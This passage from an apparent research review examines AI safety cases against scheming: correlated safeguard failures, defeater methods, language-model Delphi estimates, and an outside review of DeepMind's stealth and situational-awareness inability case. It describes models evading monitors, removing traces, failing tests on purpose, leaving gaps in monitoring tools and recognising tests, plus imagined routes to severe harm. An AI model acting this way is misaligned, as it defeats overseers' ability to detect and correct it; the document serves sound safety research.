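| Capabilities become extreme or jump | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AIs collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
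| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong) are all vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions. On this analysis, a developer that used all three would be exposed to the same five as a developer that used only human feedback. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because at least one of the two withstands each condition except the last. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on whether developers can combine them.

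Some experimental evidence suggests that different safety techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and others, who trained a model to misbehave when it saw a particular trigger. Human feedback, training on good examples and adversarial training together could fail to remove the behaviour.

The table contains only judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as safe from both. Knowing that a condition is shared also doesn't show how likely it is.

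The scope of the seven techniques matters more for a safety case. All seven are ways of designing, training or adjusting an AI, so for M they would mostly support a single leg, trustworthiness. Using more of them might strengthen that leg but would not add another. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety tests, though they consider both promising additions because these methods work so differently from the seven.

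### What researchers have measured

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how often safeguards against jailbreaks fail together. If two safeguards miss attacks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures on the same inputs, the probability that both miss an attack is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Then 1% of attacks get past both if ρ is 0, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5 and 10% if ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes half the benefit of independence, but the second safeguard is still worth having.

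Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small, older open models, using 100 harmful requests. They first ran the same attack twice with no safeguard, and success on individual requests had a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs. They then compared all 21 pairs of safeguards, and no pair's correlation was clearly different from 0.62. Much of the correlation arose because some requests are easier to get a model to answer, whichever safeguard is used. M's reviewers and its monitor could likewise miss the same flaw simply because it is subtle.

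This result shows only that the experiment could not find the diversity that people assume, not that the safeguards share a weakness. The experiment also found that estimates based on testing each safeguard alone understated how many attacks got past all seven together, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The only safeguard that stopped nearly all of the first attack let through 3% of it, but let through 19% of a second kind of attack that used a thirtieth of the search effort. A measured correlation may therefore hold only for the attackers in the test.

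Alotaibi and Ahmed could not measure the baseline precisely on the more safely trained of the two models, since attacks on it succeeded too rarely. This is a problem for safety cases, because it becomes harder to measure whether two safeguards fail together as the safeguards improve.

The seven safeguards would all belong to the control leg. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) takes up the same question for fixed rules and AI judges that check an agent's actions. It cites measurements of correlated errors in language models from different companies, and Knight and Leveson's much older finding that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently. So buying the monitor from another AI company might help M's team, but the purchase would not be evidence of independence. None of these measurements compares an inability leg with a control leg.

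### Why RobotCorp's case moved away from inability

Barrett and colleagues first asked whether RobotCorp could rely on Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 model lacks the ability to scheme. They found doubts they could not resolve, so they combined this argument with two others, one based on physical limits on the robot and one based on oversight of the code.

DeepMind's inability argument depended on oversight, because it assumed that a company's existing oversight works as well against an AI as against its employees. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the "inability case" was a control case, and that a customer who buys the model does not get DeepMind's oversight with it. They withdrew the assumption because it included no measurable quantity.

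Instead, they require the checks to catch a target share of harmful changes planted by an opponent who writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. Several doubts about whether reviewers can outsmart the agent no longer apply, because the case doesn't claim that they can. Underperformance in capability tests also matters less, since the checks examine the code the agent actually writes.

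Barrett and colleagues expect to drop the inability leg, partly because it makes the case incoherent, since the case relies on an argument it elsewhere describes as flawed. They also think inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems, and cite the stealth and awareness of their situation that OpenAI's agents showed in the attack on Hugging Face.

The remaining arguments are better separated but unproven. Barrett and colleagues have yet to gather the evidence for the new controls, and they changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to fund more work on it. They also have not justified combining the arguments to claim that the risk from scheming in product code is below 1 in 40,000. If oversight and the physical limits each failed independently once in 200 attempts, the risk would be exactly 1 in 40,000. A shared cause of failure with a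 probability of 1 in 1,000 would raise the risk to at least 40 times that figure.

### The case for weak legs and the case against

Dung and Mai argue for several protections because no single technique is good enough for catastrophic risks. Every technique depends on people who write code and machines that break down, so none can be arbitrarily reliable. They add that a less reliable technique can be the better investment if it fails under different conditions. Suppose M's existing leg fails with probability 0.1. Adding a leg that fails with probability 0.05, but only when the first one does, leaves a 0.05 probability that both fail. Adding an independent leg that fails with probability 0.2 instead leaves a 0.02 probability that both fail.

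Several weak legs can look like a strong case. Suppose M's team has three legs and 30% doubt about each. Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent gives 0.3³ = 0.027, or about 97% confidence. But if 20 points of each leg's doubt come from the possibility that M recognises tests, the legs share that doubt, so the joint doubt is slightly above 0.2 and confidence is only about 80%. That is still better than the 70% from one leg, but the team would be wrong to treat the case as nearly certain. Even 97% confidence would leave far more risk than RobotCorp's case allows.

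Adding a weak leg is also easier for a developer than repairing one. Each added leg gives more reading to reviewers, who notice how many legs there are before they notice what the legs share. A leg that rests on the same assumption as another may therefore do more harm than good in a finished case, even if it doesn't weaken the logic. RobotCorp's inability leg seems to be an example.

### What would count as evidence of independence

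Barrett and colleagues record the objection that RobotCorp assumes its checking tools are diverse because it chose them for diversity. They propose measuring whether the tools miss the same flaws. M's team could plant 1,000 harmless flaws and show every one to both the reviewers and the monitor. If the reviewers missed 50 and the monitor missed 100, both would miss about five of the same flaws if their misses were independent. Thirty shared misses would be evidence of a shared weakness, or of a group of flaws that are hard for anyone to find.

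The team should then have attackers try to break the whole system, since tests of its parts can be misleading, and repeat this with attackers who work differently. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures happen less than once in 40,000 attempts, the team would need about 120,000 representative attempts without one. Counting failures is not enough at that level, so the team also needs a reason in the design to expect joint failures to be rare, such as a physical limit that no software can change.

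Inability and trustworthiness are harder to compare because each is a single claim about M, true or false, with no series of failures to count. Researchers could instead train many models to hide an ability or a goal, then check whether capability tests and behavioural tests miss the same ones. If one kind of test usually caught the models that the other missed, the team would have some reason to treat the legs as separate, at least for schemers that resemble these models.

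## 2024 to 2026: experiments on finding and weighing doubts

M's team can't test whether two legs share a weakness until someone suspects one. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers asked engineers how they look for doubts like this, published lists and forms to help them, and tried using language models to propose doubts or estimate how likely they are.

### What practitioners report

Diemert and colleagues recruited their 19 interviewees through their own professional contacts. The interviewees had worked in assurance for an average of 16 years. One interviewer asked everyone the same prepared questions, and two analysts separately labelled the topics in the transcripts. They agreed on 57% of the detailed labels at first and on 97% after discussion.

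All 19 interviewees had relied on review by colleagues or outsiders, 12 had used defeaters and 9 had used checklists. One interviewee's organisation had already written a safety case for each release of its product when it first tried doubting its own claims. It found "something like 25 problems" that the earlier cases had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix.

This account comes closest to a comparison between two ways of building a safety case, and its result favours starting from doubts. But the engineers already knew the product well from writing the earlier cases, and any fresh review might have found some of the 25 problems. The figure also comes from one person's memory, and Diemert and colleagues do not report how serious the problems were.

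Interviewees generally valued defeaters but reported three problems with them. They had no rule for when to stop looking for more, whereas methods such as failure modes and effects analysis have criteria for when the work is complete. They were unsure whether to leave answered doubts in the finished case, where readers unfamiliar with the method might criticise them. They also found that an author can often reword a claim as a defeater, or the reverse.

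Thirteen of the 19 interviewees disliked methods that calculate confidence, and only two had used one on a real system. One interviewee asked whom to trust if two engineers put in different numbers. Diemert and colleagues add that nobody can tell from a result of 0.82 whether to release a product, or whether 0.87 would be enough. Seventeen interviewees said that assessing confidence, by whatever method, had helped their projects, but only six described using the results to support a decision to deploy. The sample was small and included only people who work on assurance cases, so it may not represent engineers who prefer other methods.

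### Lists and forms for doubts

Engineers without a stopping rule can at least check whether they have considered every kind of doubt. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched 20 years of publications for safety arguments with stated defeaters. Many papers contained part of a safety case but no defeaters. The researchers ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. Two of them sorted the doubts independently and then agreed on seven categories. The table gives a drone example of each and a similar doubt about M.

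| Category | Doubt about a drone | Doubt about M |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Two one-minute flights used little power, but the mission lasts eight minutes | The failed attempts were short, but M's tasks are long |
| Context | Strong wind drains the battery | Engineers leave M working overnight |
| Evidence | Wind tests left out turbulence | Testers used an earlier version |
| Requirements | The stated radio range may ignore trees and buildings | The rule that people must review changes does not define "change" |
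| Structure | The transmitter has no backup | Nothing replaces the monitor if it crashes |
| Adversary | Someone jams the radio | An intruder takes over M's account |
| Uncertainty | Something unforeseen confuses the obstacle detector | M causes harm in a way that nobody has listed |

Gohar and colleagues tried the categories on a safety case they were writing for a system that authorises drone flights, but left trials with other users for later work. So nobody knows whether the list helps engineers find more doubts. Six arguments are also too few to show how common each category is. Another limit is that M's team could fill in the last row without identifying any particular danger. Gohar and colleagues also warn that fixed categories might make engineers less creative.

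The same group later studied how engineers record doubts. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. A card based on these criteria records, among other things, who raised the doubt, what they assumed, how the team responded and what risk remains. Writing the cards made vague doubts easier to notice, including several published defeaters that amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work."

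One example card challenges the claim that a drone reliably detects nearby aircraft. The drone combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft, and the safety argument depends on each sensor making up for the others' mistakes. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify errors that they share, and the problem occurred in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed response is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which would reduce glare but would not fix poor calibration or the radar clutter that the card also lists. A reviewer can see the mismatch because the card puts the causes and the response side by side.

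A second example covers circuits made of DNA, and the team published 12 more cards from seven systems. The cards evidently suit very different technologies. But the researchers filled them in themselves and left user studies for later, so they have not measured whether reviewers who receive cards find more faults.

### Language models as critics

Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo understood the notation of eliminative argumentation. They gave it 22 questions. Eight were about how the notation's parts connect, seven were about the parts' wording and meaning, and seven were requests for examples, such as a claim with a rebutting defeater. Two researchers who knew the notation scored each answer from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect).

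| Type of question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Structure | 1.125 |
| Examples | 1.35 |
| Meaning | 1.78 |
| All 22 questions | 1.40 |

The two researchers' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.75. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues liken the overall score to a grade of A, but they did not compare the model with people or other models. The model could also choose its own claims to doubt. Knowing that a rebutting defeater begins with "Unless" is much easier than finding the weak step in someone else's argument, which the researchers left for a later phase.

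Two other projects from 2024 attempted the harder task: CoDefeater, by Gohar and colleagues, and work on AI-supported eliminative argumentation by Viger and colleagues. Gohar and colleagues call both approaches promising, but say that they cover a limited range of defeaters and still need people to judge the results. They also list hallucination, in which a model makes things up, as a problem. Discarding an invented doubt takes a reviewer some time, but a long list of plausible doubts is more dangerous if it persuades the team that the search is complete.

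By 2026 Gohar and colleagues could also cite two 2025 works on using language models to review assurance cases, one of them from NASA. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, so its scores are a poor guide to how newer models would do. M's company would also have trouble choosing a model for the review, because M should not review its own safety case and a model trained on similar data might overlook the same dangers as M.

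### Estimating how likely a doubt is

Barrett and colleagues gave language models a different job in their 2025 study of the cyber inability template. They wanted to know how likely each defeater was to be right. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own:

1. They created 50 virtual experts from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave each one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst.
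2. Each virtual expert estimated a probability.
3. If the standard deviation of the estimates was 10 percentage points or more, the experts received the answers and tried again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers varied least between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues first tried this on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The virtual experts were better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that the probabilities they gave were closer to how often the events happened. The virtual experts also tended to disagree more on questions they got wrong, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

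The researchers then ran the procedure ten times for each of the template's eight defeaters.

| Defeater | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Developers have incentives not to shut the model down | 67% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Evaluators may choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 points |
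| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers cannot see all the ways others enhance the model | 62% | 7 points |
| Attackers' own data undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| The model schemes and resists the extra training | 19% | 5 points |

Barrett and colleagues take the small spread as a sign of consistency, but it is weaker evidence that the estimates are right. All 50 virtual experts were the same model, so they could share a mistaken belief that would recur each time the procedure was repeated. The Metaculus questions had known answers, but the 71% for monitoring cannot be checked against one. The probabilities for some statements are also hard to interpret. Serious attacks certainly *may* stay undisclosed, so the 69% must refer to a stronger claim, such as that enough attacks are hidden to invalidate the template's list of risks.

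### Why the numbers were hard to justify

Barrett and colleagues also calculated confidence in part of the template's argument, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. They made up probabilities for its seven parts. Monitoring got 0.6, revising the safety case 0.9 and shutting the system down 0.8. The side-claims about the evidence for these three got 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and the side-claim that the steps follow without delay got 0.8. If the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is

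0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The more cautious method adds the doubts instead. They total 1.5, which is more than 1, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. A manager would get an answer of 17% or zero, depending on the method, even though none of the seven inputs looks hopeless. A total confidence of 95% requires 99.3% confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult to reach for claims about the future, such as whether executives will really follow a costly shutdown procedure.

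The calculation leaves out connections between the parts. The same budget and staff might support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so a shortage could harm all three. The calculation also penalises thoroughness, as Bloomfield and Rushby recognised. Assurance 2.0 lets authors adjust the result by hand, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce or compare.

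Better arithmetic would not solve the problem of novel attacks, which the template relies on monitoring to catch. If the monitoring might be too slow, the team has to judge whether the remaining doubt is tolerable, which means estimating the damage from attacks nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the system's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They also found that trying to produce the numbers could improve a safety case even when the numbers were unreliable.

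### Which doubt to investigate first

In Assurance 2.0 a single unresolved defeater leaves the top claim unsupported, so the team has to deal with all of them eventually. The order still matters, because one finding may force a redesign that makes other investigations pointless. Barrett and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Investigate doubts that threaten the logic of the argument.
2. Next, take those that would require the widest changes to the system or the safety case if they proved right.
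3. Rank the remaining doubts by a score, and start with the highest.

The score is

(w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) ÷ (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the doubt is right. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the doubt. Effort is an estimate of how much work it would take to investigate the doubt. All three run from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ beforehand.

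Barrett and colleagues illustrate the rule with two doubts about the seven-day claim, again with invented numbers. One is that past attacks of new types went undetected for weeks. Refuting it would raise confidence in monitoring from 0.6 to 0.85, and in the whole claim from 0.17 to 0.25. The other is that managers under pressure ignore the shutdown procedure. Refuting it would raise confidence in the shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9, but in the whole claim only from 0.17 to 0.20.

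| | Attacks go undetected | Managers ignore the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score with all weights at 1 | 0.83 ÷ 0.6 = 1.38 | 0.68 ÷ 0.8 = 0.85 |

The team should therefore investigate undetected attacks first. Impact hardly affects the result, since without it the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues note that the impact figures are small and advise teams to try different weights. But changing w₃ never changes the order, because it divides every score by the same number. A team short of staff could not use w₃ to favour easier investigations, although Barrett and colleagues offer the weights for that kind of purpose.

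The score also adds the chance that a doubt is right to the benefit of finding it wrong. Suppose M's team has two doubts that each need an effort of 0.5. The first is 90% likely to be right, but refuting it would add nothing to confidence. The second is 30% likely to be right, and refuting it would add 0.3. With equal weights they score 1.8 and 1.2, so the team would start with the first doubt, even though refuting it would not raise confidence. The formula also leaves out how severe the harm would be.

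The first two steps are more useful. Two doubts remain about M's sabotage tests. The attempts may have been too short, and M may have failed on purpose. Either would make the tests weaker evidence about M's real work, so the team would investigate both before it needed a score.

### Whether a search for doubts finds more faults

None of these studies gives one group of engineers a doubt-led method and another a claim-led method, then compares the faults they find or the decisions that follow. Diemert and colleagues ask researchers to validate methods of assessing confidence through controlled experiments and full-scale case studies, and to report how much work the methods take. Thirteen of their interviewees named the extra work as a barrier. If a doubt-led team found more faults after spending twice as long, the extra time might explain the difference.

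Barrett and colleagues recommend looking for doubts in three rounds, first within the team, then with a challenger from elsewhere in the company and finally with outsiders. They compare the process to a trial, in which the opposing lawyers' biases largely cancel out. In their example, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch by accident. One person involved said the reviewers found the problem partly because they were not inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

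This supports using outside reviewers, however the original authors built their case. It is less certain that the biases cancel out, because M's developers know far more about M than outsiders do.

### What a count of doubts measures

Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", which means leaving out, misclassifying or selecting doubts to make a case look robust. If a company used the number of answered doubts as a sign of safety, this practice could make that number misleading.

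Even honest authors can raise the score by rewording claims as doubts. M's team had answered three of five doubts about its tests, giving a Baconian score of 3|5. If the team took ten claims it had already supported, such as "The testers recorded every attempt", and rewrote each as a doubt, such as "But the testers failed to record some attempts", the score would become 13|15. As a percentage, the score would rise from 60% to 87%, although nobody would have learned anything new about M and the same two doubts would still be open.

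A long list of doubts doesn't show that a system is dangerous either, since a careful search of a safe system may turn up more doubts than a hurried search of a dangerous one. A reviewer of M's case would learn more by reading the two open doubts, then asking who looked for others and why the team dismissed the ones it did.

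## 2025 to 2026: an outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

In April 2026 an outside team published a review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the doubts the case had left open. Phuong and colleagues at the company had set out the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). The case's top claim is that the model, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

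### DeepMind's argument

The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who is watching, together with the ability to use that knowledge. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
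2. The model lacks at least one of these.

In symbols, with "not" for the lack of an ability:

severe harm ⊃ (stealth ∧ awareness)

not stealth ∨ not awareness

If both lines are true, the model cannot cause severe harm.

Phuong and colleagues supported the first step partly by comparing AI with employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

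They supported the second step with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In a stealth test, the model has an ordinary task and a forbidden side task that it must complete without getting caught. For example, it must make a user miss a meeting while acting as the user's assistant. The testers compared the model's results with people's. One test requires the model to break a rule and remove the traces, and another requires it to get prohibited content past an automatic monitor. In most of the awareness tests, the model can finish its task only if it realises that it must first change a configuration file.

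Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests and did not reliably pass the awareness tests. The results were less reassuring in a test of whether models can steer a person towards a bad decision. Current models did so undetected 35–56% of the time.

### How the reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-invented Assurance 2.0, the method they used. The team had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong clarified the top claim before the project started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end.

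The work had seven steps:

1. The team studied safety cases and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each member read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down doubts.
3. The team examined the scope of the case, the decision it was meant to support and the logic of its argument.
4. They drew up a model of the system that the case was about.
5. They worked out routes by which it could cause severe harm.
6. They weighed the evidence and searched for counter-examples.
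7. They wrote counter-cases.

The reviewers followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to use. They also praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument, releasing its tests and stating many of the doubts itself.

### What the top claim covers

Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers described it as harm on a scale that matters to humanity and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers objected that nobody can check a safety claim without knowing what it rules out. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

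The reviewers also could not tell where DeepMind meant to use the model. "Internal deployment" might mean DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. A mistake in one of those products could affect billions of people.

DeepMind's paper contains no model of the whole system, so the reviewers made one with eleven components. These include the AI's memory, tools, permissions and monitors, and the people who approve its work. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model. The other components can supply abilities that the language model lacks. A memory that lasts between sessions can build up knowledge of the company that no single test would reveal. Software that lets the model take many actions in a row can combine harmless-looking steps into something dangerous.

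DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers point out that its engineers would be trying to improve planning and situational awareness during that time, because both make an AI more useful. The case therefore needed to state what result would invalidate it sooner.

### Whether severe harm requires stealth

The first step of the argument depends on a claim about people, that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers looked for counter-examples and put two at the centre of their criticism:

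- **CrowdStrike:** On 19 July 2024 this security company sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
- **Knight Capital:** On 1 August 2012 this trading firm installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

At both CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, a change went through an ordinary approval process and the usual controls failed to stop it, without anyone needing stealth. The CrowdStrike incident refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it, because one exception disproves a claim that something "cannot" happen. The Knight Capital incident does not refute it, because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion.

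Both were accidents, and DeepMind's argument is about deliberate harm. A saboteur could have submitted the same faulty update, and it would have looked just as innocent, but they would first have had to find a change that would pass the checks and cause enormous damage. CrowdStrike's engineers made theirs by mistake, so the incident is little evidence of how hard it would be to find one on purpose. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader hid unauthorised trades that cost the bank billions of euros. This is closer to scheming, but they do not examine how much stealth it took.

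The accidents matter more if DeepMind keeps its broad top claim, which covers any severe harm by a misaligned model. Most of the paper discusses only harm through scheming, but the reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broader wording deliberately because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm of either kind. If DeepMind narrowed the claim to scheming, the CrowdStrike outage would not directly refute it, but the case would no longer cover accidents.

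The comparison with employees also has to allow for how much more an AI can do. Suppose one code change in ten million passes review and then causes severe harm. An engineer who makes 1,000 changes a year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such harm that year. If copies of M, the coding model, made a million changes, the chance would be

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or nearly 10%, without M being any stealthier than the engineer. DeepMind's own list of doubts includes the point that AI agents may have more opportunities to cause harm than people.

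The reviewers then imagined routes to harm inside Google. In one, an engineer lets a coding agent change settings on systems close to live services. The change passes automatic tests, and a colleague approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. When traffic next rises, Google's cloud service fails for airlines, hospitals and payment companies. The agent needs only the ability to write code. The reviewers judged this moderately plausible without extra safeguards, but they had no inside information about Google's actual safeguards.

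In a slower route, a misaligned model helps write the tools that DeepMind uses to test and monitor AI. It leaves small gaps in them, which a more capable successor exploits months later. The model would probably need situational awareness for this, but not stealth on par with the best humans, because people could not closely check everything it wrote.

The published support for the first step was also thin. DeepMind cited expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of the two papers it relied on also discusses failures that can occur without that awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training. For the claim about employees, DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy.

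The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness. If severe harm requires both abilities, as the first step of the argument claims, showing that the model lacks one is enough. But if either ability is enough for severe harm, a model that lacks only the other could still cause it. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might get the information it needs from the instructions people give it. A situationally aware model with no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight.

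### How far the tests support the second step

Two reviewers asked of each result how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false, the comparison behind the confirmation measures in Assurance 2.0. They gave their answers in words:

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
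| The model lacks top human-level stealth in real use | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails these tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient awareness in real use | Weak |

The support is weaker for claims about real use because a model could fail the tests for other reasons. In the awareness tests, it might know that a configuration file was blocking it but lack the persistence or skill to change it. It might also fail on purpose.

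The number of tests also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nine of the eleven awareness tests involve noticing that a configuration file has to change, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They found only two of the five stealth tests informative, the ones about removing traces and evading a monitor. Two others counted slightly against DeepMind's claim.

DeepMind's argument is partly protected against weak evidence because it only needs the model to lack one ability. But both branches of the argument rely on the same kind of test, so a model that recognised tests and hid its abilities could defeat both. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no argument in the paper that ruled it out.

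The reviewers did not put numbers on any of this, because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. Although the team included one of the method's inventors, the two reviewers who did the weighing did not find the resulting ratings directly useful. They did find that the weighing made them look at the evidence from several angles.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases against the parts of the argument that carried most weight.

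In the first, they argued that DeepMind's tests cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities. One of its six lines of argument is that testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, and that safety-critical systems often need rates around one in a billion. The calculation that required 4,603 failure-free tests of reactor software for a rate of one in 1,000 would require about 4.6 billion for one in a billion. The reviewers did not show that an AI inside Google needs to meet such a strict target, but DeepMind had not set any target.

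The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind had not said who reviews the model's work, how fast they can step in or who can shut the model down. People reviewing AI output also tire, come to trust it and face pressure to approve it quickly. The outside reviewers argue that if AI systems help to write the monitors, a misaligned model can attack oversight too.

In the third, they argued that tests of a finished model are not enough, however good they are. A company also needs to control updates, protect its testing software from the model, give someone the authority to stop a release and employ competent safety staff. A failure in any of these could make the test results misleading. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI safety cases in general.

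A counter-case in Assurance 2.0 can be used to argue that the system is unsafe. These three are used to argue only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, which is easier to show. Even if all three are correct, the model could still be safe.

### What the method added

The best evidence about the value of Assurance 2.0 comes from the team's first, unstructured reading. The members' combined notes from that reading already contained many of the concerns that the team later developed. All the members could see that the case was incomplete, but those with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance noticed more problems.

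At the end of the project, the team went back to the first notes and found four significant points that six weeks of structured work had not developed:

- The case covers whether the model can scheme, but not whether it would.
- It treats scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks, though a model might have it in part.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
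- DeepMind calls the argument an inability argument, but its reliance on oversight makes it look like a control argument.

The last point later became central to the RobotCorp study, and DeepMind has published work on the first point in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*. A team that relied only on the structured steps could have missed both points.

The structured work turned general doubts into specific ones. The reviewers attached each defeater to the claim it challenged and often suggested a remedy. They list 20 defeaters, but mark ten as doubts that DeepMind had already stated while still expecting its case to hold in the near future. Under Assurance 2.0, DeepMind would have had to answer each doubt or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, and the reviewers found no such explanation. This suggests that the method's rule about open doubts mattered at least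 as much as its help in finding them.

The review does not include the full list of first doubts, so readers cannot count how many concerns came only from the later steps. The team had finished studying the method the week before the first reading, so that reading was not a fair test of working without it. No second team reviewed the same case in another way, and Bloomfield had an interest in his method doing well. The reviewers say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information.

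The reviewers also judged the case by the standards for a decision to deploy an AI, though it may not have been meant to support one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model to users, cites the case. But DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory, and the reviewers could not tell whether the case had influenced any decision or was only research. If it was only research, their findings show how far it was from supporting a deployment, but they do not show that DeepMind deployed the model without good reason. The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the whole field. The published review reports no comments from DeepMind on the draft.

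### The open defeaters in RobotCorp's case

Barrett and colleagues followed up the review in August 2026 with the RobotCorp study. RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's claim about severe harm because RobotCorp's threshold for an unacceptable loss is $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold. RobotCorp also considers any death unacceptable.

Barrett and colleagues summarise the doubts about RobotCorp's own case in a table of 18 defeaters. They had replaced the claim that one of these attacked, and the other 17 remained unresolved. Eleven of the 17 concern the argument inherited from DeepMind, which Barrett and colleagues plan to remove. The other six are:

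- The agent may act faster than overseers can respond.
- The four properties that make the code checks reliable may share a weakness.
- Nobody has an established standard for checking whether several harmless-looking changes add up to an attack.
- The target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm has no derivation.
- Using the agent may change how employees behave in ways that nobody can foresee.
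- The safety team may use the agent despite a ban, without anyone noticing.

Removing the inherited argument would cut the number of open defeaters from 17 to six and make the case more consistent, but it would not make any robot safer. Barrett and colleagues say that an open defeater shows where more evidence is needed, not that the case will fail. This does not fit the fifth doubt well, because they also say that more evidence and better arguments cannot resolve it.

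The reviewers recommend that AI developers give customers a safety case for the model as a component, as makers of car and railway parts do. It would state the conditions under which its claim holds, the ways the model can fail and what the customer must do. RobotCorp could then have started from DeepMind's list of failures instead of working out its own.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

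A manager who approves the RobotCorp project would have to judge those six doubts, and might not understand them. Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that companies can now use AI to produce safety documents that look coherent even if nobody there understands them. Readers may not notice their own lack of understanding, because people often believe they understand a complex system until somebody asks them to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

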